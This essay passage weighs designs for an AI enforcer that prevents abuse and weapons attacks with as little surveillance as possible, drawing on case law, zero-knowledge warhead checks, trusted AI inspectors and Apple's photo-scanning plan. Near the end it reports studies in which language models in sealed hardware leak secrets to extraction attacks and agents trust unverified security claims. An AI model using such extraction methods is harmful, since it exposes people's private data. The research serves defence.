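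Monitoring materials is less reliable for biological weapons. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann contrast them with nuclear weapons, whose production involves objects large enough for satellites to provide useful information. A biological weapon may need only a small laboratory, a few people and equipment with many innocent uses. They think preventing such attacks would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state. Pathogens also multiply, so finding 98.5% of the samples achieves very little if someone can grow more from the rest.

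An enforcer can still make dangerous work harder at points that almost everybody has to pass through. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each order with the genes of known pathogens. This screening reveals information only about their customers. It won't stop someone who makes DNA with a machine at home, unless the machine is built to block dangerous sequences and its owner can't alter it.

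The illegal drug trade shows how much can get past such controls. Peterson and colleagues point out that it continues on a huge scale despite decades of enforcement, and that a secret weapons laboratory could use the same hidden financial channels. They ask how many of those channels would survive if governments legalised drugs. Legalisation would be an unusual way to reduce surveillance, since the enforcer would permit more in order to have fewer hidden dealings to search.

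An enforcer that watches only materials misses violations that require nothing unusual. A parent can beat a child without buying anything, and tracking kitchen knives would reveal little about stabbings because people mostly use them to cook.

### Waiting for a call for help

An enforcer could also do nothing until someone asks for help. Every citizen would have a button that works anywhere, and the enforcer could look into a home only after someone inside had pressed it. By Critch's measure, there is no exfiltration before the call. The call does send information out of the house, but the caller chooses to send it, and she agrees to whatever the enforcer then sees of her. Her husband hasn't agreed to be seen, but he has little ground to object if he is attacking her.

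This suits a healthy adult who notices an intruder downstairs. Many others couldn't use the button, or not in time:

- A baby doesn't know what it is for, and a sleeping or unconscious person can't press it.
- The victim of a slow poison or a hidden camera doesn't know that anything is wrong.
- Someone whose attacker has a knife at her back may have less than a second.
- A wife may be too afraid of her husband to call, like the women in *Opuz v Turkey*.
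- A digital mind can call only if the owner of its computer lets the signal out.
- The passengers on a train can't raise an alarm about a pathogen that is still in somebody's spare room.

Some of these people could rely on others. A teacher might notice a child's bruises, or a nurse might visit every family with a baby and see the baby alone. But bruises appear only after a violation has happened. And a family that wanted to hide a baby could avoid registering the birth, so no nurse would come.

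Reversing the signal would help a few more people. Everyone would confirm once a day that they were well, and the enforcer would treat silence as an alarm. This would cover a person who has lost consciousness, and it may save a captive whose captor has taken her button away. But if each person forgets on one day in a thousand, a world of eight billion people would produce eight million false alarms a day. The enforcer would then have to look into millions of homes or wait longer before responding. A captor could also press the button himself or, if the device recognises its owner, force her to press it.

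So an alarm fails to protect the people least able to protect themselves, to whom Dalrymple's scoring rule gives the most weight. It would still be useful alongside other designs. Adults who can call for help may not need cameras in their homes, and the enforcer could limit its more intrusive methods to people who can't. But it would have to identify those people, and it couldn't tell from outside whether a woman hasn't pressed the button because her husband forbids it or because she has no reason to.

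### Strengthening boundaries from within

People with better defences may need to call for help less often. In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes speeding up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as encryption, vaccines and cleaner indoor air. He calls this approach "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation or democracy. If everyone is hard to hurt, he argues, there is less need for a central authority to keep them safe.

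Cleaner air works even if nobody knows who released a virus. Suppose each infected person would infect three others, and filters, vaccines and masks prevent 70% of those infections. Each case then leads to 0.9 new ones on average. If an attacker infects ten people on a train, the total number of cases before the outbreak dies out is about

$$\frac{10}{1-0.9} = 100.$$

The defences have prevented a pandemic without surveillance of spare rooms. But a hundred violations still occurred, so the defences can meet Neyman's aims better than Dalrymple's.

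Defences against force may have no such comfortable margin. Lakin's *Protecting agent boundaries* describes AI assistants that would shield people from physical threats if nanotechnology, the precise control of matter at the molecular scale, turns out to work. A commenter objected that even a block of impenetrable material protects its contents only up to a certain energy of impact, beyond which an attacker strips it away. The commenter thought that only mutual destruction could deter attackers in the long run. Lakin thought that physical defence does have the advantage if a large enough part of society coordinates. Another commenter noted that somebody could wipe out humanity without touching anyone's boundary, by blocking out the sun.

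Coordinated defence begins to resemble an enforcer again. Peterson and colleagues reject top-down surveillance because it tends to lead to abuse. They favour the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler's idea of an "active shield", a network of automated systems that detect and respond to attacks. They consider this much more achievable than preventing people from preparing attacks. The systems would also watch one another and physically act against any that malfunctioned. No single institution would control the network, but they expect it to hold "an effective monopoly of force". People who didn't want its protection would still have to live under its rules.

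They also see no simple way to start such a shield. Designers could work out the details long before anyone could build it, and every country might prefer that all switch it on together. But the first country able to build it could attack before its rivals were ready. Even a country that didn't want to attack might do so for fear that another would.

Strong defences also protect people who do harm behind them. Encryption that protects someone's messages from a blackmailer also protects the blackmailer's messages from the police. Unbreakable walls protect a house from burglars, but they also prevent a captive from escaping and anyone else from breaking in to free her. If the walls block every signal too, the enforcer can't detect her from outside and needs a sensor indoors. Stronger walls can therefore increase the surveillance that a guarantee requires.

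Since boundaries nest, the enforcer could strengthen each person's skin instead of the walls of the house. Suppose every child has one of Lakin's shields. It has to let in a spoon and a vaccine but stop a fist, and it has to let a parent pull the child away from a road but not drag her into a cellar. To do this, the shield must watch and understand the child's surroundings, much as the enforcer would. It might do so without sharing what it observes, which is less intrusive than a central record of every home. But somebody has to set its rules. If the parents do, an abusive parent can switch it off, and if they can't change it, the family lives with an enforcer that follows the child from room to room.

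### Making violations impossible

If a design makes a violation impossible, nobody has to watch for it. Michael Rich (2013) calls such devices and designs "impossibility structures" in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*. One example is a car that measures the driver's alcohol level and won't start if it is too high. Police then don't have to stop drivers at random, and the law can take effect before anyone is killed.

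The car prevents drunk driving by testing every driver, including those who never drink, although the result needn't leave the car. A wall keeps burglars out without observing anyone, but it also keeps out guests. Skin that no blade could cut would prevent every stabbing without surveillance, but it would have to detect consent to let a surgeon operate. So a design can make a violation impossible without observation only if the harmful act differs physically from every act that people want to allow.

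Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether governments should make crimes impossible even where they can. The case in favour is easy to make for a cut-off that stops a car when its driver is drunk. The driver loses nothing he had a right to do, his potential victims are safer, and nobody goes to prison. But a simple cut-off works the same way whatever the circumstances. Someone who has been drinking may need to drive an injured friend to hospital because no ambulance can reach them, and the cut-off would prevent a trip that a court could have excused afterwards.

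The legal scholar Roger Brownsword has raised a more general worry about what he calls "technological management". If machines prevent people from doing wrong, people may have fewer chances to do right because they think it is right. This is a weak reason to permit a beating, because a child in danger has more at stake than an attacker's moral development. It is a stronger objection to an enforcer that prevents every small trespass, since people might get little practice in respecting one another. Technological management could also make a bad law impossible to break. Rosa Parks could refuse to give up her seat on a segregated bus in 1955 because the law depended on people to obey it.

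Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, took the idea to its limit around 2001. His "Sysop", short for system operator, was a superintelligence that would serve as the operating system for all the matter in human space. People could do as they liked with what was theirs. An attempt to harm someone else without their consent would fail, just as a program fails when it tries to open a file without permission.

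The Sysop is, in effect, Anderson's reference monitor applied to the physical world. Anderson's monitor could ignore what a program did inside its own memory, because the hardware kept programs apart. No such barrier separates a parent's hand from a child's face, so the Sysop would have to check the hand's movements and understand them well enough to allow a hug but not a blow. It would leave fewer violations unprevented than any of the other designs, at least if someone can tell it exactly what counts as one. But it would need as much information as a camera in every room would provide, and control over everything in those rooms.

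That control might not count as infiltration under Critch's formula. If the Sysop's rule never changes, it works like a law of physics, and knowing the Sysop's state doesn't help anyone predict what happens in the house. Infiltration from the rule is then zero, even though the Sysop could stop any movement there. The measure would rise only once the Sysop's behaviour began to vary in ways the household's own state didn't explain, perhaps because someone had changed its goals. By then the Sysop would already control every home on Earth, whereas a surveillance system that went wrong in the same way would still need police or robots to enter them.

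## Designs that report only violations

Another group of designs lets the enforcer's sensors reach everywhere but limits what they report, whereas the designs so far limit what the sensors can reach. A sealed device would inspect the spare room and report only whether it had found a violation. By Critch's measure, such an alarm leaks far less information than a camera. Some householders who would refuse a camera might accept the alarm, and an enforcer with an alarm in every room might still be able to keep its promise.

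### Tests that react only to contraband

Police dogs already work roughly like this. In *United States v. Place* (1983), federal drug agents seized a traveller's suitcases at one New York airport and took them to another, where a trained dog sniffed them. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, but the Supreme Court reasoned that the sniff was not a search at all. An officer who opens a suitcase sees clothes, letters and medicines. The dog leaves it shut and reveals only whether it contains drugs. (The agents lost anyway, because they had held the luggage for 90 minutes.)

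In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Court applied this reasoning to a car that police had stopped for speeding. It held that nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in contraband, and that a test that reveals only contraband therefore takes nothing a person was entitled to keep private. If that is right, premise 5 has an exception, because the only information that leaves the car is information the owner had no right to withhold.

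Justice David Souter dissented, calling the infallible dog "a creature of legal fiction". He cited a study in which dogs gave false alerts in 12.5% to 60% of artificial tests, depending on the length of the search. After a false alert, the police open an innocent person's boot and see everything in it. A verdict protects privacy only if it is nearly always right, or if people can act on it without looking further.

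Drugs are also unusually easy to test for, because the law forbids merely possessing them. A dog can recognise their smell without knowing what the owner is doing, but it couldn't use smell to tell a stabbing from surgery.

The Court has been stricter about homes. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), agents in the street pointed a thermal imager at a house to look for heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The Court ruled five to four that this was a search. The imager could also reveal innocent details, such as when someone takes her nightly bath.

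In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), police brought a drug-sniffing dog to a front door. Five justices held that this was a search because visitors have implied permission to walk up and knock, but not to bring a dog to look for evidence. Three of them would also have found a search on privacy grounds. The majority didn't decide whether police may check a house from the street with a sensor that reacts only to contraband, the kind an AI enforcer would want.

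### Five parts of a controlled flow

Designs like the dog's are examples of what Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) call structured transparency in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces agreed standards about who may know what, when, and what they may do with the knowledge. Drexler, who also thought of the active shield, suggested the name. Forethought's case for its own watchman depends on something like this being possible.

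The dog solves what Trask and colleagues call the bundling problem, which is that useful information usually comes attached to other information. A driving licence proves that someone is old enough to enter a bar, but it also shows her name and address. There is also a second problem, the copy problem, which is that anyone who receives information can usually reuse it as they like. People often try to solve both by trusting an overseer with the data, but the overseer then knows more than anyone else and also needs oversight.

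Structured transparency has five parts. Applied to a sealed sensor in the spare room, they would require the following:

- **Input privacy:** whoever processes the sensor's readings can't see them, much as a postal worker can't read a letter in a sealed envelope.
- **Output privacy:** whoever receives the verdict can't work backwards from it to learn what else is in the room.
- **Input verification:** the readings really come from this room, now, and from a sensor that nobody has altered.
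- **Output verification:** the agreed test really produced the verdict.
- **Flow governance:** nobody can change the test, or who receives the result, without the consent of the people entitled to a say.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, and secure multi-party computation lets several people calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Both can in theory handle any computation, although they are slow. An auditor could use them to search a company's accounts for signs of fraud and learn only the result.

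Output privacy here depends on flow governance, because limiting the device to "yes" and "no" protects the householder only if the enforcer can't keep asking new questions. The room in the earlier example could be in any of 1,024 states. Each answer to a well-chosen question halves the possibilities, so ten answers can identify the state exactly.

Trask and colleagues admit that these tools are "morally agnostic". Someone could train an algorithm on encrypted records of people's online activity and use the results to manipulate those people without ever seeing any individual's data.

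### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Nuclear disarmament poses a very similar problem. If a treaty requires a country to dismantle warheads, inspectors must check that the objects it hands over are real warheads, but the host country won't reveal their design. The traditional answer is an "information barrier", a machine that measures the object in full and then shows only a green or red light. The host worries that the machine will leak the design, and the inspectors worry that the host has tampered with it.

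In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed never recording the sensitive measurement. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

They explain it with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, pouring the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs, counts the marbles and confirms that each pair matches, so he can be fairly confident that the tenth does too. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of that last pair. If Bob counts equal totals, the bags held equal numbers, but he can't tell how many of the marbles came from the bags.

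The three developed a simpler version in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, describe how an inspection could work:

1. The inspector chooses a reference warhead, perhaps from a missile on active duty, and the host declares that the other items are identical to it.
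2. Both sides agree on $N_{\max}$, the number of tiny bubbles that neutrons would produce in each detector if nothing stood in the way.
3. The host, in private, preloads the detectors with a negative of the warhead's image. If a real warhead would let through enough neutrons for 500 of 1,200 bubbles at some position, the host preloads that detector with 700.
4. The inspector decides at random which set of preloaded detectors goes with which item.
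5. A neutron beam passes through each item onto its detectors, and both sides count the bubbles.

For the detector at position $i$, the expected total is

$$(N_{\max} - N_i^{\text{ref}}) + N_i^{\text{item}},$$

where the bracket is the preload. If the item matches the reference, the two $N_i$ terms cancel and every detector shows about $N_{\max}$. The image is flat. A fake leaves bumps and hollows where it differs from the real thing.

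The inspector learns nothing even from the random variation in the counts. Bubble counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, and the sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson. A total of about 1,200 therefore varies by about $\sqrt{1{,}200} \approx 35$, whether it consists of 700 and 500 or of 200 and 1,000, so the inspector could have generated such numbers without seeing a warhead.

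The random choice in step 4 deters cheating, because a host who prepared special detectors for a fake couldn't be sure they would end up behind it. In a slide deck, Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round with two items and 95% after five. Philippe and colleagues calculate that, with ten items and a test that passes a mismatch 10% of the time, a cheating host has at most a 19% chance of escaping detection in a single round. If rounds are independent, 14 of them reduce this chance to less than one in ten billion ($0.19^{14} \approx 8 \times 10^{-11}$), the miss rate that the guarantee seemed to require for homes.

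An experiment tested the principle on patterns of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under a hood, using seven detectors. The method could distinguish a pattern identical to the reference from altered ones. The test was modest, with one beam energy, one viewing angle and nobody trying to cheat.

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories reviewed the 2014 proposal in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* and found problems that matter even more for homes. They point out that the comparison shows only that the items are alike. Without a reference warhead that inspectors trust for other reasons, the items "could also all be statistically equivalent to an empty container".

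A failed test also reveals some of what the preload was supposed to hide. An honest host can fail if an item is slightly out of position, and if the neutron source never switches on, the detectors show the whole negative. A false alarm therefore casts suspicion on an innocent party and also gives away part of its secret, and repeating the test makes one more likely.

The method works because warheads of one type are nearly identical. Innocent spare rooms vary too much for any one of them to serve as a reference. Inspectors could look for agreed attributes instead. Between 1996 and 2002, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on a system that would confirm only that an item contained plutonium of a certain kind and minimum mass. An enforcer might check flasks for known pathogens in the same way. But nobody can list the physical attributes that distinguish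 every beating from every rough game.

The protocol also needs a host who wants to prove something, because the host prepares the detectors and presents the items. A householder who refuses inspection does neither. Zero-knowledge methods could make it easier for people to consent, but the enforcer would still need their consent.

### Inspectors that forget

An AI can recognise things that no physical template describes. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, propose using one as a trusted go-between. The parties agree on the model, its exact instructions, what it may examine and which answers it may give. The model retains none of the data it examines.

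In one example, a landlord wants to know whether a business tenant is damaging the premises. At the end of each day, a model examines the camera recordings with instructions to report only severe damage. The landlord and the tenant hear nothing unless the answer is "YES". In another example, a regulator checks whether a company stores customers' data dangerously, without seeing the company's code or database.

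Human inspectors remember the private things they see, such as the inside of a bedroom. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that AI inspectors can have their memories wiped after an inspection and can devise new tests during it, but that it is unclear when they will be capable and reliable enough. Shumailov and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, which many models have since overtaken, on a simple checking task. They gave it 1,000 random networks whose points each had one of three colours, and asked whether any connected points shared a colour. It was right only 35% of the time. It did better at writing a program to do the check, so it may be better to use ordinary software to check whatever can be defined exactly.

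The larger difference from the warhead protocol is that the AI sees everything. Keeping what it sees secret depends on where it runs, usually a "trusted execution environment", a protected part of a computer that the machine's owner can't read. This environment also produces a signed certificate, called an attestation, showing which program is running. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose using such environments to test the safety of AI models when the auditor and the developer don't trust each other. Neither has to reveal its material, and a public registry records the result.

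*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) addresses how secure a sealed environment must be to protect inventors, who can't sell an idea without revealing it and may not be paid once they have. In its scheme, AI agents for the inventor and an investor examine the invention inside the sealed environment. If the agents agree on a price, the investor gets the invention; otherwise, the system deletes the session.

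Since real seals can fail, the inventor splits the secret among machines run by several companies, so that $k$ of them would have to break their seals to read it. Let $\omega$ be the secret's value, $p$ the chance of detecting each break-in and $C$ the penalty for each company if anyone detects one. The limit that Stephenson and colleagues derive amounts to saying that collusion doesn't pay as long as

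$$(1-p)^k\,\frac{\omega}{k} \;\le\; \left(1-(1-p)^k\right)C.$$

With three companies, an even chance of detection and a penalty of €10 million, the secret is safe up to a value of €210 million. With one company, the limit is €10 million. (These figures are made up.)

An enforcer's inspectors would guard something far more valuable than an invention. If what they see is worth €1 per home to a blackmailer or a government, a billion homes would be worth almost five times the three-company limit. The calculation also assumes that the companies fear the penalty. The enforcer was meant to prevent violations because deterrence never works on everyone, but this design would rely on deterrence to protect the privacy of every home.

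Two studies from 2026 tested parts of such systems. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested whether AI agents can tell a sealed environment from an unsealed one. The researchers had ten models act for inventors in 2,000 trials and scored how much each reply revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The average score was 0.30 when the agents read that the environment was not sealed and 0.45 when they read that it was. A valid certificate raised the average only to 0.47, while a failed one cut it to 0.09.

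The agents reacted strongly to signs of danger, but on average they trusted an unsupported assurance almost as much as proof. Individual models varied widely. GPT-4o, for example, disclosed 71% less after seeing a valid certificate. The certificates were simulated, and nothing ran in a sealed environment, partly because outsiders couldn't have read the replies from one. A householder who relied on such an assistant to deal with the enforcer's inspector might let in an impostor.

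A working system followed in September. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, put three fairly small language models into sealed hardware, gave them documents containing sensitive details and attacked them with questions designed to extract those details. Without further protection, the models leaked in 49% to 100% of these attacks, depending on the model and task. The hardware kept outsiders from reading the computer's memory, but the models still revealed secrets in their answers. Extra training and a second AI that checked and rewrote answers cut leaks to 4% of attacks or less.

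Those models answered in free text, and a plain "yes" or "no" would leak much less information. But an observer can still learn something from the length of an answer or from which records the system reads. Duddu and He therefore made every answer take equally long to generate and had the system read the whole database in a fixed order for each question. These changes cut an observer's success rate at picking out a relevant record from 63% to 5%. An enforcer would similarly have to examine every home equally, since anyone who could see which homes it examined most closely would learn whom it suspected.

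The resources needed for that kind of secrecy grow in proportion to the number of records, and Duddu and He consider more than 100,000 records impractical. Their defences also require someone to specify the sensitive details in advance, and do not account for attacks on the hardware.

### Scanning phones for images of child abuse

The closest thing to a real attempt at universal inspection was Apple's plan, announced in August 2021, for iPhones in the United States to check photos before uploading them to its iCloud storage service. The phone would convert each photo into a short code, designed to survive resizing, and compare it with the codes of known images of child sexual abuse. Neither Apple nor the phone's owner would learn the result of any single comparison. Apple could decrypt reduced versions of the matching pictures only after an account reached about 30 matches, and an employee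 would then check them before reporting anyone.

Apple claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account was below one in a trillion per year. In its tests, three of 100 million innocent photos matched, and it cautiously assumed a rate of one in a million. At that rate, someone with a million innocent photos has about a 63% chance of at least one false match. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least 30 is roughly one in $10^{33}$. But people take many nearly identical photos, so the errors may not be independent.

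The estimate also did not cover deliberate deception. Within two weeks, researchers had produced unrelated pictures with identical codes, which raised the fear that someone could frame an innocent person. Apple replied that its final version would differ and that a second check on its servers would catch such pictures.

The threshold protects innocent people, but it also means the system doesn't report someone who has only a few known images. It can't recognise new images. A match comes too late to protect the child in the picture, although it may lead the police to someone who would abuse others. Apple's design could have helped to catch many offenders, but it could not have guaranteed that nobody would abuse a child.

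In October 2021, fourteen computer scientists, including Harold Abelson and Ronald Rivest, published *Bugs in Our Pockets*. They argued that scanning on people's own devices exposes things the owners never shared with anybody. Whether a phone checks only photos on their way to the cloud or everything it stores depends on company policy, which a government could press the company to change. Outsiders also can't easily check the list of images the phone searches for, because nobody can publish a collection of abuse images to prove that it contains nothing else.

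Apple had tried to address this by including only codes supplied by child-protection organisations in at least two jurisdictions. It postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023 it told a campaign group, much as its critics had argued, that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

The European Commission's proposal of May 2022 was broader. Under it, authorities could order messaging companies to look for known abuse images, new ones and "grooming", in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. A list of codes is enough to find known images. Finding new ones requires judging what a picture shows, and detecting grooming requires understanding a conversation.

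Such judgements can go wrong. The New York Times reported in 2022 that a father in San Francisco had photographed his small son's infected groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, which didn't by themselves show why he had taken them. The company closed his account and the police investigated him. The police cleared him, but Google still refused to restore the account.

The European Parliament decided in November 2023 that scanning orders should cover only people or groups under reasonable suspicion and should exempt end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. The member states' governments argued until November 2025, then settled on a version that dropped compulsory scanning and let companies continue to scan voluntarily. The two sides still had to negotiate a final law, but neither was asking for the universal scanning that the Commission's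 proposal would have allowed.

### Places nobody has declared

Apple's system would have checked only the photos people uploaded, and the warhead protocol checks only the items a host presents, so neither can show that there are no other photos or warheads. For example, a country can prove that ten declared warheads are genuine while hiding an eleventh in a tunnel.

After the Gulf War of 1991, nuclear inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside the facilities it had declared to the IAEA. The agency responded by looking more widely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the agency's present approach as a combination of accounting for declared material, visits, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. The extra methods help because a weapons programme is large and leaves traces, whereas a locked cellar with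 one captive in it may leave none.

Treaties on AI would face the same difficulty with hidden copies of a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that strict security could keep a model inside a known data centre from the beginning, so inspectors wouldn't have to search the world for copies. It also predicts that whistleblowers will be important. Neither remedy suits a home, because people and knives were everywhere before any enforcer existed, and the only person who knows about the captive may be her captor.

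The enforcer could instead search for hidden rooms with another yes-or-no test, which checks whether a house contains any space without a working sensor. This would require a scanner that can see through walls and floors, but people would learn only the result. The scanner would have to cover the whole inhabited world and repeat its checks often, because people can build new rooms at any time. It would work only if nothing could block it. Each sensor would also have to keep confirming that it works, because a broken sensor would report nothing even if a violation occurred.

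People have to accept an inspection that reaches everything, because a guarantee that covers only the rooms they choose to present doesn't protect the captive. Their privacy then depends entirely on the seal and on the rules for what leaves it.

### Acting on a verdict

The landlord's model reviews the recordings at the end of the day, which is soon enough to deal with a damaged wall but too late to protect a child from a beating. In the system that Duddu and He built, a harmless answer took 10 to 12 seconds, mostly because of the second AI's check. A stabbing can take less time. Faster computers would shorten the delay, but the inspector would still have to recognise a violation while someone could still stop it. It would often have to predict the violation, and nobody can define exactly what a violation looks like before it happens.

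A single "yes" also isn't enough to rescue anyone. Whoever enters the kitchen has to know who is attacking whom, where they are standing and whether someone is only using the knife to cook. The enforcer could unseal the room as soon as the alarm goes off, but then every false alarm would violate the privacy of an innocent family.

Alternatively, the sealed device could act by itself, say by locking a door or restraining an arm. Then no information ever has to leave the room, even after a false alarm. But the family would be living with a device that can physically restrain them, and people outside couldn't check whether it had restrained the right person without breaking the seal.

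### Adding to the list

A sealed inspector with a fixed question will eventually become outdated, because someone will make a pathogen that isn't on its list. An enforcer that has promised to prevent every violation must be able to add it. Forethought gives a larger example: if anyone discovers a new way to destroy the universe, all the watchmen have to learn about it so that they can prevent it. But whoever can add a pathogen can also add a banned book, and because of the seal, nobody else would know that the inspectors had started looking for books.

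Protections can also be removed. Peterson and colleagues favour monitoring by a network of automated agents that reveal nothing to people until something meets a condition everyone has agreed on. They cite ThinThread, which William Binney started at the US National Security Agency, as an early example. It filtered data and encrypted what it held on individuals until a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled ThinThread shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and, on their account, later replaced it with a similar system that lacked the filtering and encryption.

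Cryptography could make this harder by dividing control. The inspectors might accept a new entry only after a hundred independent groups, including some that distrust the enforcer, had signed it. But the groups would have to see what a proposed entry detects before they could judge it, and for a new pathogen that could mean giving all hundred a description of something they might misuse. They would also need time to agree. If that took a month and the pathogen took two weeks to grow, someone could grow it in a spare room before the inspectors were able to detect it.
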